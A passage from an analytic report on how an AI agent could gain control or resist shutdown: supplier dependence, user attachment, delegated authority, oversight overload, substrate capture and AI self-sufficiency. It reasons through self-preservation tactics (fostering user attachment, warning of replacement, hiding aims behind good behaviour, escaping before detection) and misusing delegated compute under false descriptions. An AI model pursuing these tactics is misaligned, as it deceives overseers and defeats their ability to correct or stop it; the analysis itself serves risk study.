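### Why each supplier may carry on

Unless ordered to stop, suppliers may go on serving an agent even if they all think it is dangerous. Suppose ten companies each earn $1 million a year from an agent, and each company's service adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion disaster. Each company then adds $10 million to the world's expected losses. But if a company would bear only 2 percent of the damage, its own expected loss is $200,000, so it comes out $800,000 ahead by continuing.

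If all ten companies continue, each earns $1 million and faces $2 million in expected losses. They face a *collective action problem*, because they would all be better off if they all stopped, but none gains by stopping alone. Legal liability could solve it, because a company that expected to pay for more than a tenth of the damage it risked would stop out of self-interest.

The problem gets worse when suppliers can replace one another. If any of ten hosts can run an agent, one host's refusal stops it only if the other nine also refuse. If each host independently refuses half the time, the other nine all refuse about 0.2 percent of the time. A host can then accurately say that the agent would go elsewhere. But if the agent needs all ten hosts, any one of them can stop it by refusing.

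Suppliers could agree to refuse service together (Emerson's fourth method), though competitors that jointly boycott a customer may break antitrust law. They would also have to agree that the danger was real. Sourbut points out that people struggle to act together even on climate change, where the harm is relatively clear, and that agreement is harder on uncertain risks like those from AI.

### Too big to fail

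Even a government that can order a shutdown may not want one. A business is *too big to fail* if its collapse would harm others so much that the authorities would rather keep it going.

The phrase became popular after the rescue of Continental Illinois, one of the ten largest banks in the United States. In May 1984, depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Roughly 2,300 smaller banks had funds there, and regulators feared many of them would fail too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation promised to protect all the bank's depositors and general creditors, including those owed far more than the insurance limit, and the bank stayed open.

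The people who had controlled the bank did much worse. The government replaced its top managers and took about 80 percent of the ownership, and the old shareholders lost almost everything. People could likewise keep an indispensable AI agent's service running but take over its accounts, change its instructions or put another model in its place. Being too big to fail would keep the agent in control only if nobody else could run the service.

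The Pentagon's use of Claude is a more recent case of an organisation being slow to drop a supplier. Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Claude, starting on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Pentagon took more than seven months, saying in early October that it had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran in the week before that announcement.

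In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon wanted what Claude provided and at first couldn't easily get it elsewhere. Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Claude was also built into Maven, the department's main system for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how painful it can be to remove such tools once they are integrated.

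The Pentagon gave no reason for missing its deadline, and dependence on Claude may not fully explain it. The lawsuits were ongoing, and Kahn told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The article also quotes a source close to Palantir, which runs Maven, as saying that replacing one model with another is simple. Rebuilding the work that people had organised around Claude was the slow part.

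The Pentagon meanwhile signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which made Claude easier to replace. Dependence on Claude probably delayed its removal but didn't make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's conditions. An AI agent in a similar position might gain several months. It could find that time very useful for moving elsewhere, but almost useless if it had nowhere to go.

### How much people depend on AI services

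Outages show what happens when AI services stop unexpectedly, and they have become much more common. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that major disruption days on the leading AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day counted if users reported more than ten times as many problems as usual. These figures mostly measure unreliability, but they also suggest that many customers can tolerate short interruptions, or they would have left.

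A customer who often loses a service has good reason to arrange a substitute, but the substitute may fail on the same day. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at the same time, according to RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). Microsoft's cloud service also had trouble, which led to speculation about a common cause. An agent that relied on all three companies for its models could have lost all of them that morning without anyone deciding to cut it off.

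Longer withdrawals reveal more about dependence. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to spend four working days without language models. The ten who followed the rules put off some tasks, gave up others and accepted lower standards in their writing. One developer felt unable to find bugs without help. A student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week.

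However, some participants found that colleagues gave them better help than the models did, and some understood their own work better. They agreed to go without the models for about $48 each. That sum is a poor guide to the price of permanent withdrawal, because they knew they would have the models back within days, and people who couldn't manage without them had good reason not to volunteer. But the researchers deliberately chose heavy users, so most workers would probably have had less trouble.

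Larger studies of earlier systems found little harm from losing access. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research that found no significant overall loss in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the research, which used data from 36,000 users, found that experienced developers became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones produced more and better work.

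*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites similar evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who studied a call centre whose staff used an AI assistant. They found that during outages the workers still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used the assistant, apparently because they had learned something from it.

In both cases, though, people still did the work with help from AI. A company that had given a whole job to an agent and laid off its staff would have nobody to take over, so the effects of losing a 2023 chatbot are a poor guide to how badly that company would be hurt.

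### A model that people campaigned to keep

People may also resist the shutdown of an AI system because they are attached to it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed somewhat surprised by the reaction, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

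Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on the social network X. About 27 percent expressed personal attachment to the model, while about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. This fits Sourbut's expectation that emotional dependence could be as much of an obstacle as economic dependence. But the posts came from 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

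GPT-4o's return was also temporary. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after restoring it. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had since made its newer models warmer and more customisable, giving users the alternative they had lacked in August. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent is still probably hundreds of thousands of people, but they were no longer enough to change the company's mind.

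GPT-4o did nothing to gain those six months. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could deliberately encourage such attachment and warn its users that a replacement was coming. This would work much less well if the agent's owner could offer users something they liked just as much.

### Acting before anyone notices

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think people may never get the chance to decide whether to stop an AI system. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an article on the book's website, predicts that an AI system smarter than people would hide its plans until it could escape, for example to stolen computers or a data centre in a hostile country. By the time its operators noticed, copies of it would be running in places they couldn't reach.

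According to the website, companies also don't like to switch off a source of revenue, and they have explained away earlier warnings. When models made plans to steal their own files, companies decided that the models were too incompetent to succeed or that the tests were unrealistic.

The usual reply is that large holdings attract attention. If each of the 20 or so doublings from $1 million to $1 trillion carried a 10 percent chance of discovery, an agent would have only about a 12 percent chance of getting there unnoticed. For an even chance, it would have to keep the risk per doubling below about 3.4 percent, which would be difficult once it was one of the richest parties in the world.

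But the reply about wealth is much weaker against an agent whose only goal is to keep running somewhere, since a dozen rented chips attract very little attention. OpenAI took 91 days to notice that one of its models had spent somebody else's test coins. An agent might also gain control through a single cyberattack rather than years of saving, and watching for large balances would not reveal that in time. I think the reply is a good answer to worries about gradual accumulation, but it is mostly irrelevant for anyone who believes a highly capable system could escape suddenly.

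Hiding also prevents an agent from becoming too big to fail, because people who don't know they rely on it won't campaign to keep it. The agent could sell its services through companies that conceal its role, but then it would need those companies to keep the secret.

An agent can avoid much of this drawback by hiding its aims instead of its size. Sourbut distinguishes between failing to notice that a system is powerful and failing to notice that its goals are harmful. A large, popular and apparently well-behaved agent could gain customers openly, and the attention its wealth attracted would do little to stop it. People would have to judge its aims from its behaviour, and switching it off would already be expensive.

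## Control over resources that belong to others

An agent may not need its own money or machines to gain control if people trust it to make decisions about theirs. Permission to make such decisions is called *delegated authority*, and it can be informal. Suppose an AI system drafts a city's budget. The council keeps the right to change the draft, but if it approves whatever the system writes, the system determines how the city spends its money.

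### The right to decide and the effective say

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company, but their control over the board is limited. The board may defer to top executives, who often approve whatever a division proposes.

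Aghion and Tirole explain this by who knows what. In their model, a principal (a chief executive, say) and an agent (a division manager) face several possible projects that look alike at first. At least one would turn out very badly, so neither wants to choose blindly. The principal investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. She approves the recommendation, because she would do worse by guessing or by doing nothing. Her expected payoff is

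E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The agent gets its way with probability (1 − E) × e, although it has no formal authority at all.

The principal should keep investigating until the marginal effort, g′(E), equals (1 − αe)B, so she checks less when the agent is more capable or seems to share her aims. For example, suppose B = 100, g(E) = 50E² and α = 0.8. If the agent finds a good project half the time, she does best to inform herself about 60 percent of decisions, and the agent determines 20 percent. If it finds one 95 percent of the time, she informs herself about only 24 percent, and the agent determines 72 percent. Checking less is reasonable here, since her expected payoff rises from 58 to about 79.

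The principal does badly only if she has misjudged the agent. If α is actually 0.2, she gets about 36 instead of the 79 she expected. If she had known this, she would have checked 81 percent of decisions and got about 52. An AI agent that only appears to share its principal's aims therefore gains as much real authority as one that does share them.

An agent also gains real authority when the people supervising it are overloaded. If an agent writes 10,000 lines of code a day, a programmer who can carefully review 3,200 lines a day can check about a third of its work, but only 3 percent of the work of ten such agents. Urgency has a similar effect on purchases, because nobody can compare suppliers properly if an offer expires in ten minutes. Having several principals can also weaken supervision, since each may leave the checking to the others.

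Aghion and Tirole find that a firm benefits when a boss is somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when the boss is too busy to overrule them. This is a weaker reason to leave AI agents unsupervised, since it's not obvious that they put in less effort when people often reject their ideas.

An uninformed principal still has some power. If she knows that one of the projects would lose money, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that its proposal isn't that one, provided she can check the proof.

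### An experiment with expert analysts

In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published an experiment on how far experts defer to an AI agent. Fifty analysts used Claude to assess an advice programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative. Each analyst had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told Claude to argue for one of the two, picked at random, without misrepresenting the data.

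According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when about 50 percent would have indicated no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, but only 6 percent of the time when it agreed.

Dahl's subtraction gives a rough measure of this. An option was chosen 86 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 percent of the time when it did not, so the agent's power over these choices was 0.72. Its power over the final recommendation was 0.18, since 54 percent of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all the cooperative's farms when the agent favoured covering them all, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. The recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold for how effective the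 programme had to be.

UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out that the study covered a single task and that the researchers had deliberately given the agents a preference. The analysts also had little reason to resist, because both options were defensible. But many seem not to have noticed the influence. When explaining their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent named the AI as the source. Officials' own accounts would therefore be poor evidence of whether they make their own decisions.

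### What AI companies let their agents decide

AI developers may have delegated more to agents than anyone else has. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how much of the work, review and decision-making in AI research these companies have handed over to agents.

AI agents do much of the work at Anthropic, and people review very little of it. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that the company adds to its codebase, and the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" there rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that this is at most about one in a million of all records.

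Companies have delegated decisions to agents less than any other part of their work. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve, so the 26 percent doesn't show that Claude controls a quarter of Anthropic's research. *rTaste* (2026), a paper on the judgement of research agents, cites METR's study of four leading companies, which found no sign that any of them let agents decide the research agenda or budget. Anthropic found a similar division in data from about 400,000 coding sessions, in which people decided what to build and the agent decided how.

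This division may not last. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful job was to set the direction. Approving a proposal also gives people less control when they can't judge it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how much say agents have over decisions, as well as how much work they do.

| What to track | Proposed measure |
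|---|---|
| Research directions | How autonomously agents do each type of task, on a scale from 0 to 5, with a warning where they lead every task in a line of research |
| Resources | Compute that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Decisions reserved for people | A list of these decisions, and every case where an agent made one anyway |
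| Human judgement | The share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject |

The last measure resembles a test already used in American airports, where the authorities project images of fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' X-ray screens. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test like this on the people who review AI agents' work. They add that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

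They give no figure for the compute that agents can allocate without approval, but it could easily exceed anything an agent might buy. If a company with a million GPUs let its agents allocate 1 percent of them, the agents would have 10,000 chips, more than 800 times as many as $1 million would rent for a year. The agents wouldn't need to take compute without permission, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency. A misaligned agent could use its share to improve its own hacking skills, or to run safety experiments that it expected to be useless, and describe either as ordinary research. The company could withdraw the compute at any time, but it would have little reason to if it believed those descriptions.

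### Influence over the systems that agents share

Agents can also gain influence over a marketplace without anyone putting them in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses *substrate* to mean the platforms, registries, tools and shared habits through which agents deal with one another. *Substrate capture* happens when some agents gain disproportionate influence over the substrate and use that influence to entrench their position.

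Reputation is one way agents could gain control over resources that belong to others. Agents with good ratings attract more business, which brings them more ratings, whatever the quality of their work. An agent could speed this up by registering many identities that give each other good ratings. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, though that doesn't show that the agents were faking ratings.

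Software tools are another way to control resources that belong to others. Reid and colleagues report that signs of AI authorship in the tools on one common type of server for agents rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. If a popular price-comparison tool quietly favours one supplier, it can affect thousands of purchases by agents that have never dealt with its author.

Money could feed the same process. A more capable agent gets better deals, the profits buy more compute, and the compute makes the agent more capable. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a marketplace experiment in which Anthropic tested the first step. People represented by Haiku, a weaker model, got clearly worse prices than people represented by the stronger Opus, yet they rated their deals about as fair (4.06 against 4.05). Customers who can't tell that they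 are getting worse deals have no reason to look for a better agent, and 11 of the 28 people who had used both models preferred the round with Haiku.

Whether a small lead would keep growing depends on how much each round of trading and reinvestment adds to it. If each percentage point gained in one round adds half a point in the next, a 10 percent lead grows by 5 points, then by 2.5, and levels off at 20 percent. If each point adds more than one further point, the lead keeps growing. The experiment tested the deals but not the reinvestment, so it doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth. The profits also normally belong to the agent's owner, so the agent gains only if the owner spends the money on it or lets it decide how to spend it.

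Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed substrate capture at scale. A marketplace's operator could limit it by capping or resetting reputation scores. On the open internet, detection would be much harder because no one can see the whole population of agents, and no one has the standing to intervene.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seeks power.

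The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems can do these things better or more cheaply, organisations that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, but as institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, people with less money have less political influence.

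This follows Emerson's rule that one party's power equals the other's dependence. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers went on strike, the government would lose $40. If AI systems did most of the work and wage taxes brought in only $10, the same strike would cost the government $5, and it could ignore the strikers.

The argument holds even if AI systems do their jobs well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work fitted human values less well.

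Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that may have helped to create them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for saying too little about the social mechanisms. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* also asks for more concrete scenarios and more evidence. Both complaints seem fair, since the argument holds only if courts, parties and voters do too little for decades, and it isn't obvious that they would.

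### Who would own the AI systems?

Wiblin argued to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, that if people own all the AI systems, the income still goes to people. This objection is a good answer to the claim that everyone would become poor, but a weaker one to the loss of influence, because owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that state might no longer need them. Many people also own very little. Duvenaud argues that even an AI system perfectly loyal to its user wouldn't solve the problem, because competition could still push everyone towards results nobody wanted.

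*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects more broadly that the plausible versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control, so familiar worries about AI takeovers and coups already cover most of the danger. It does accept that a version with moderately misaligned systems that don't seek power is distinct and might be plausible.

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. A system that does exactly what its owner asks could help a company replace its last human managers, if the owner asked for that. If "aligned" means serving everybody's long-term interests, such a system would count as misaligned, and the objection is nearly true by definition.

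The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might give them more effective control over their situation, much as a good doctor gives a patient more control over an illness. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this when α is high, since the principal in the example was better off when the agent decided more. But people would need to estimate α to know whether they are in that position.

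A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. That is plausible if the systems also keep people informed enough to know when to correct them. A system that merely obeys corrections could go for years without receiving any. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that people could end up with authority in name only even without competition between many systems. A single agent that aimed only at people's welfare could rationally leave them the right to overrule it while making sure they never used it, because its goal would give little weight to their loss of influence.

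### When taking authority back would still work

Delegated authority has advantages over accumulation for an agent that wants control. It requires no savings, it looks legitimate because somebody approved it, and a search for hidden bank accounts or stolen chips wouldn't find it. But it is easier to take away. An agent that drafts a city's budget can lose that role at the next council meeting, whereas it could keep bitcoin in self-custody even after everyone had turned against it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and cannot realistically restore it.

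Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement that helps show when restoring control is realistic. A principal lets an agent start projects without approval but can stop them later at a cost c. She intervenes only when stopping a project would save her more than c, so the agent can cause her losses of up to c without being overruled. Their political example is impeachment, which can remove a president but is too burdensome to use over minor disagreements.

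Suppose an agent chooses a company's suppliers, and its choices cost the company $3 million a year more than the best ones would. While the old purchasing staff are still there, the company can take the job back for $1 million. Once they have left, hiring and training replacements would cost $12 million. If the company looks two years ahead, the $6 million it would save by taking the job back justifies spending $1 million but not $12 million, although its legal right to dismiss the agent is the same in both cases.

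The number of people who must agree also matters. If nine council members each independently have an 80 percent chance of voting to remove the agent, a majority will do so about 98 percent of the time. If the decision has to be unanimous, the chance of removal is only 13 percent.

Even a quick decision may come after the agent has acted. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at once. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 reviews a week, staff would need almost two years to review them all, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency. Cancelling an agent's permissions would not recall a model it had already released or undo a contract it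 had persuaded the council to sign.

Revoking authority is also a decision, and the principal may be as poorly informed about it as about everything else. If the council asks the budget system whether to keep using it, the answer will carry the same weight as the system's other advice. The council needs information from another source, such as an outside auditor or a different AI system with no stake in the result.

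The council also needs staff who can still draft a budget. The city could have them draft part of it every year and compare their version with the system's. This would preserve their skills and give the council some evidence about whether the system's priorities match its own. It would also cost money every year, and if the system's drafts kept turning out better, the council would be under pressure to stop paying for it.

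## Running without human labour

A council can dismiss an AI system, and a data centre can refuse to host one, because the system needs something from them. If AI systems and their machines needed nothing from anyone, people could no longer stop them by withholding labour or services, though they could still attack the machines.

In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defined a *self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they rely on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI, a term she thinks people have watered down.

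The definition depends on both what AI systems can do and what they already have in place. Suppose they could run every power plant on Earth, but people still did the work. If everyone then died, the AIs might not build enough robots before the grid failed.

### From electricity to quartz

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Coal and gas plants need a regular supply of fuel, and even wind turbines and solar panels need upkeep. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) describes mature robots that clean solar panels and trim the plants around them. Offshore wind turbines are harder to maintain, since routine work can require a boat trip of several hours. A person typically takes a drone from site to site to check power lines for rotting poles and nearby trees.

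The AIs could keep the existing machines running only for a while, because chips eventually fail. To replace them, the AIs would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, print circuits on them with lithography machines and assemble the finished chips into servers. They would also need new buildings, new power plants, and robots to do the work and repair one another. More efficient software could fit more copies of the AIs onto the same chips for a while, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

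Globaïa, which maps the AI supply chain, lists about 400 sites. They include the quartz mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina and the Dutch town of Veldhoven, where the company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. If the AIs needed all 400 sites and had an independent 99 percent chance of learning to run each one without people, their chance of succeeding at all 400 would be less than 2 percent. But robots that could run 399 of the sites could probably run the last one too, or the AIs might find a substitute for what it made. Much of the disagreement about timing is about whether robots will become that general.

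### How long the chips would last

If the power stayed on, the AIs would probably have years to start making chips. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke points to evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran until 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, between 60 and just over 90 percent were still working, depending on their position. Goedecke considers this better evidence than the source of the common claim that AI chips last three years at most. He traces that claim to an anonymous Google architect who, he says, was probably paid for the interview.

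If 60 percent of GPUs survive six years and losses continue at the same rate, half are left after about eight years. However, people maintained Titan. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that Titan's 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards.

Companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data centre has limited power, newer chips that do more work per watt can make the old ones uneconomical to run. AIs that couldn't get new chips would have no reason to retire their old ones.

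Whole servers break down more often than the chips in them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If every failure permanently disabled a machine, 54 to 78 percent of the machines would still be working after a year.

Software can work around many of these failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. Automation often worked well, but people had to investigate many of the errors that corrupted calculations without stopping the machine. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that automated recovery on a smaller cluster of roughly 2,000 chips raised the share available for work from 86.3 to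 98.3 percent over several months. The time it took to return a broken server to use still depended mainly on when outside technicians could service it.

### Where people still do the work

Data centres already need few people for their size. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate that an AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 workers. Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should have about 1,000 permanent jobs, though building it takes 7,500 workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. Repair is harder than moving equipment, and tbreak concludes from the same trials that it still needs people.

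Even a data centre designed for orbit, where people can hardly go, would need some human labour. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that each megawatt of capacity would require about 70 replacements of failed or worn-out parts a year, or about one every five days. Robots would do most of this work. People would handle only rare mechanical, fluid and structural failures, difficult diagnoses, and the assembly of anything new.

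Chip factories depend on people much more. When Samsung's workers went on strike in spring 2026, production on its foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, fell by more than half, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026). Output at its more automated memory factories fell by only 18 percent. These figures understate how much the factories depend on people, because a strike doesn't remove managers, suppliers or the people who run the local power grid.

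Samsung wants to run chip factories with no workers by 2030, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has a similar goal. Samsung reports 85 percent fewer production staff and almost 90 percent fewer equipment failures on the packaging lines it has converted. But it has converted only some of those lines, and packaging, which encloses and connects finished chips, is only the last stage of production.

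Maintenance in chip factories still depends heavily on engineers. Samsung has set up a robotics team that will probably start with this work (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). It has also joined its rivals SK hynix and Micron to standardise how factory robots charge (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). Competitors seldom cooperate on charging equipment unless they expect to use many robots.

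The supply of robots is another limit. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

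The tightest constraint on making humanoid robots is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Making 10 million humanoids a year would also take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to staff the factories. These estimates don't account for robots, which could eventually take over some of this work. Until then, AIs would need many people to build the robots that could replace human labour.

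### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. The magazine *Asterisk* published a debate between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

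Cotra expects AI's progress in cognitive work to lead to progress in physical work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that AI systems would probably beat the best human experts at any remote computer work by the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could be making the chips and doing the repairs. She thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and the methods that improved language models are now improving robots too.

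Lee thinks physical technology almost always takes longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from universal. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid robot that can do everything a human body can to the 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones he expects the AIs to need.

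He puts particular weight on durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. To see why this matters, let L be the hours a robot works before it wears out, and c the hours of robot labour needed to replace it, including the mining and the parts. The robots can maintain their numbers only if

L > c,

and the share of their time left for anything else is 1 − c/L. If a replacement takes 1,000 hours of labour, robots that last a week (168 hours) will die out. Robots that last five years of continuous work, or about 43,800 hours, spend only 2 percent of their time replacing themselves. Small improvements in durability could therefore make a large difference near the threshold and hardly any far above it.

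Lee also argues that it is often cheaper to combine a specialised robot with a person who does the last 1 percent of the job than to build a robot that can do everything. Companies could therefore automate almost all physical work and still have no reason to automate the rest. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will probably take over many of the remaining tasks together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

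Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra thinks companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then because it is profitable, or that the systems will be able to work it out by trial and error.

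Lee's example of delivery robots is weak evidence about chip factories, because delivering lunch earns very little, while AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. His argument is stronger for a remote mine or a telephone pole, where automating the last task might save only one worker's wages. To be self-sufficient, AIs would have to automate the work in those places too, unless they found a way to do without them.

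Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make, and how capable, cheap and easy to repair they are. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer. But if specialised machines replaced many workers in the AI supply chain while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency, whereas Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. To settle this, Cotra wants somebody to count how many people the chain needs and track the number over time.

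Lee considers another route possible, which the count might not show in advance. Highly intelligent AI systems could direct laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, bypassing most of the present supply chain. She thinks this could take decades.

### How many people, and how skilled

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way to machines making people unnecessary. She defines each by what would happen if nobody could work in a sector. The table applies them to AI production, meaning everything from mines and power plants to finished chips.

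| Milestone | Effect of removing all human labour from AI production |
|---|---|
| None reached (today) | Production stops |
| Adequacy | Production continues, perhaps extremely slowly |
| Parity | Production falls by less than it would if the AIs were removed instead |
| Supremacy | Production rises |

Even if machines can do the necessary work without people, the AIs aren't self-sufficient if chips fail faster than the machines can replace them. Suppose there are 10 million chips, 8 percent fail each year, and the machines can make 500,000 a year without people. The stock then shrinks until failures equal production, at 500,000/0.08, or 6.25 million chips. The AIs could keep that many running, but they would have to expand production to grow.

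Supremacy is far beyond this point. Cotra compares it to chess, where a human partner can now do no better than approve the computer's moves. She thinks AI systems with supremacy in production would be better than people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, including fighting. Every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

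Milestones short of running entirely without human labour may matter sooner. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to persuade or coerce enough people to keep itself running. The skill required also matters, because somebody who has spent 20 years learning to maintain a lithography machine is hard to replace, while an AI system could direct an unskilled worker through a camera and an earpiece.

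Lee thinks AIs could run a society of such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people tolerated it. But he expects it to take tens of millions of workers, partly because of geography, since somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine jams. Covering one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so 50,000 sites with one post each would need about 210,000 people, even if they had almost nothing to do most of the time.

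### Ruling people whose work you need

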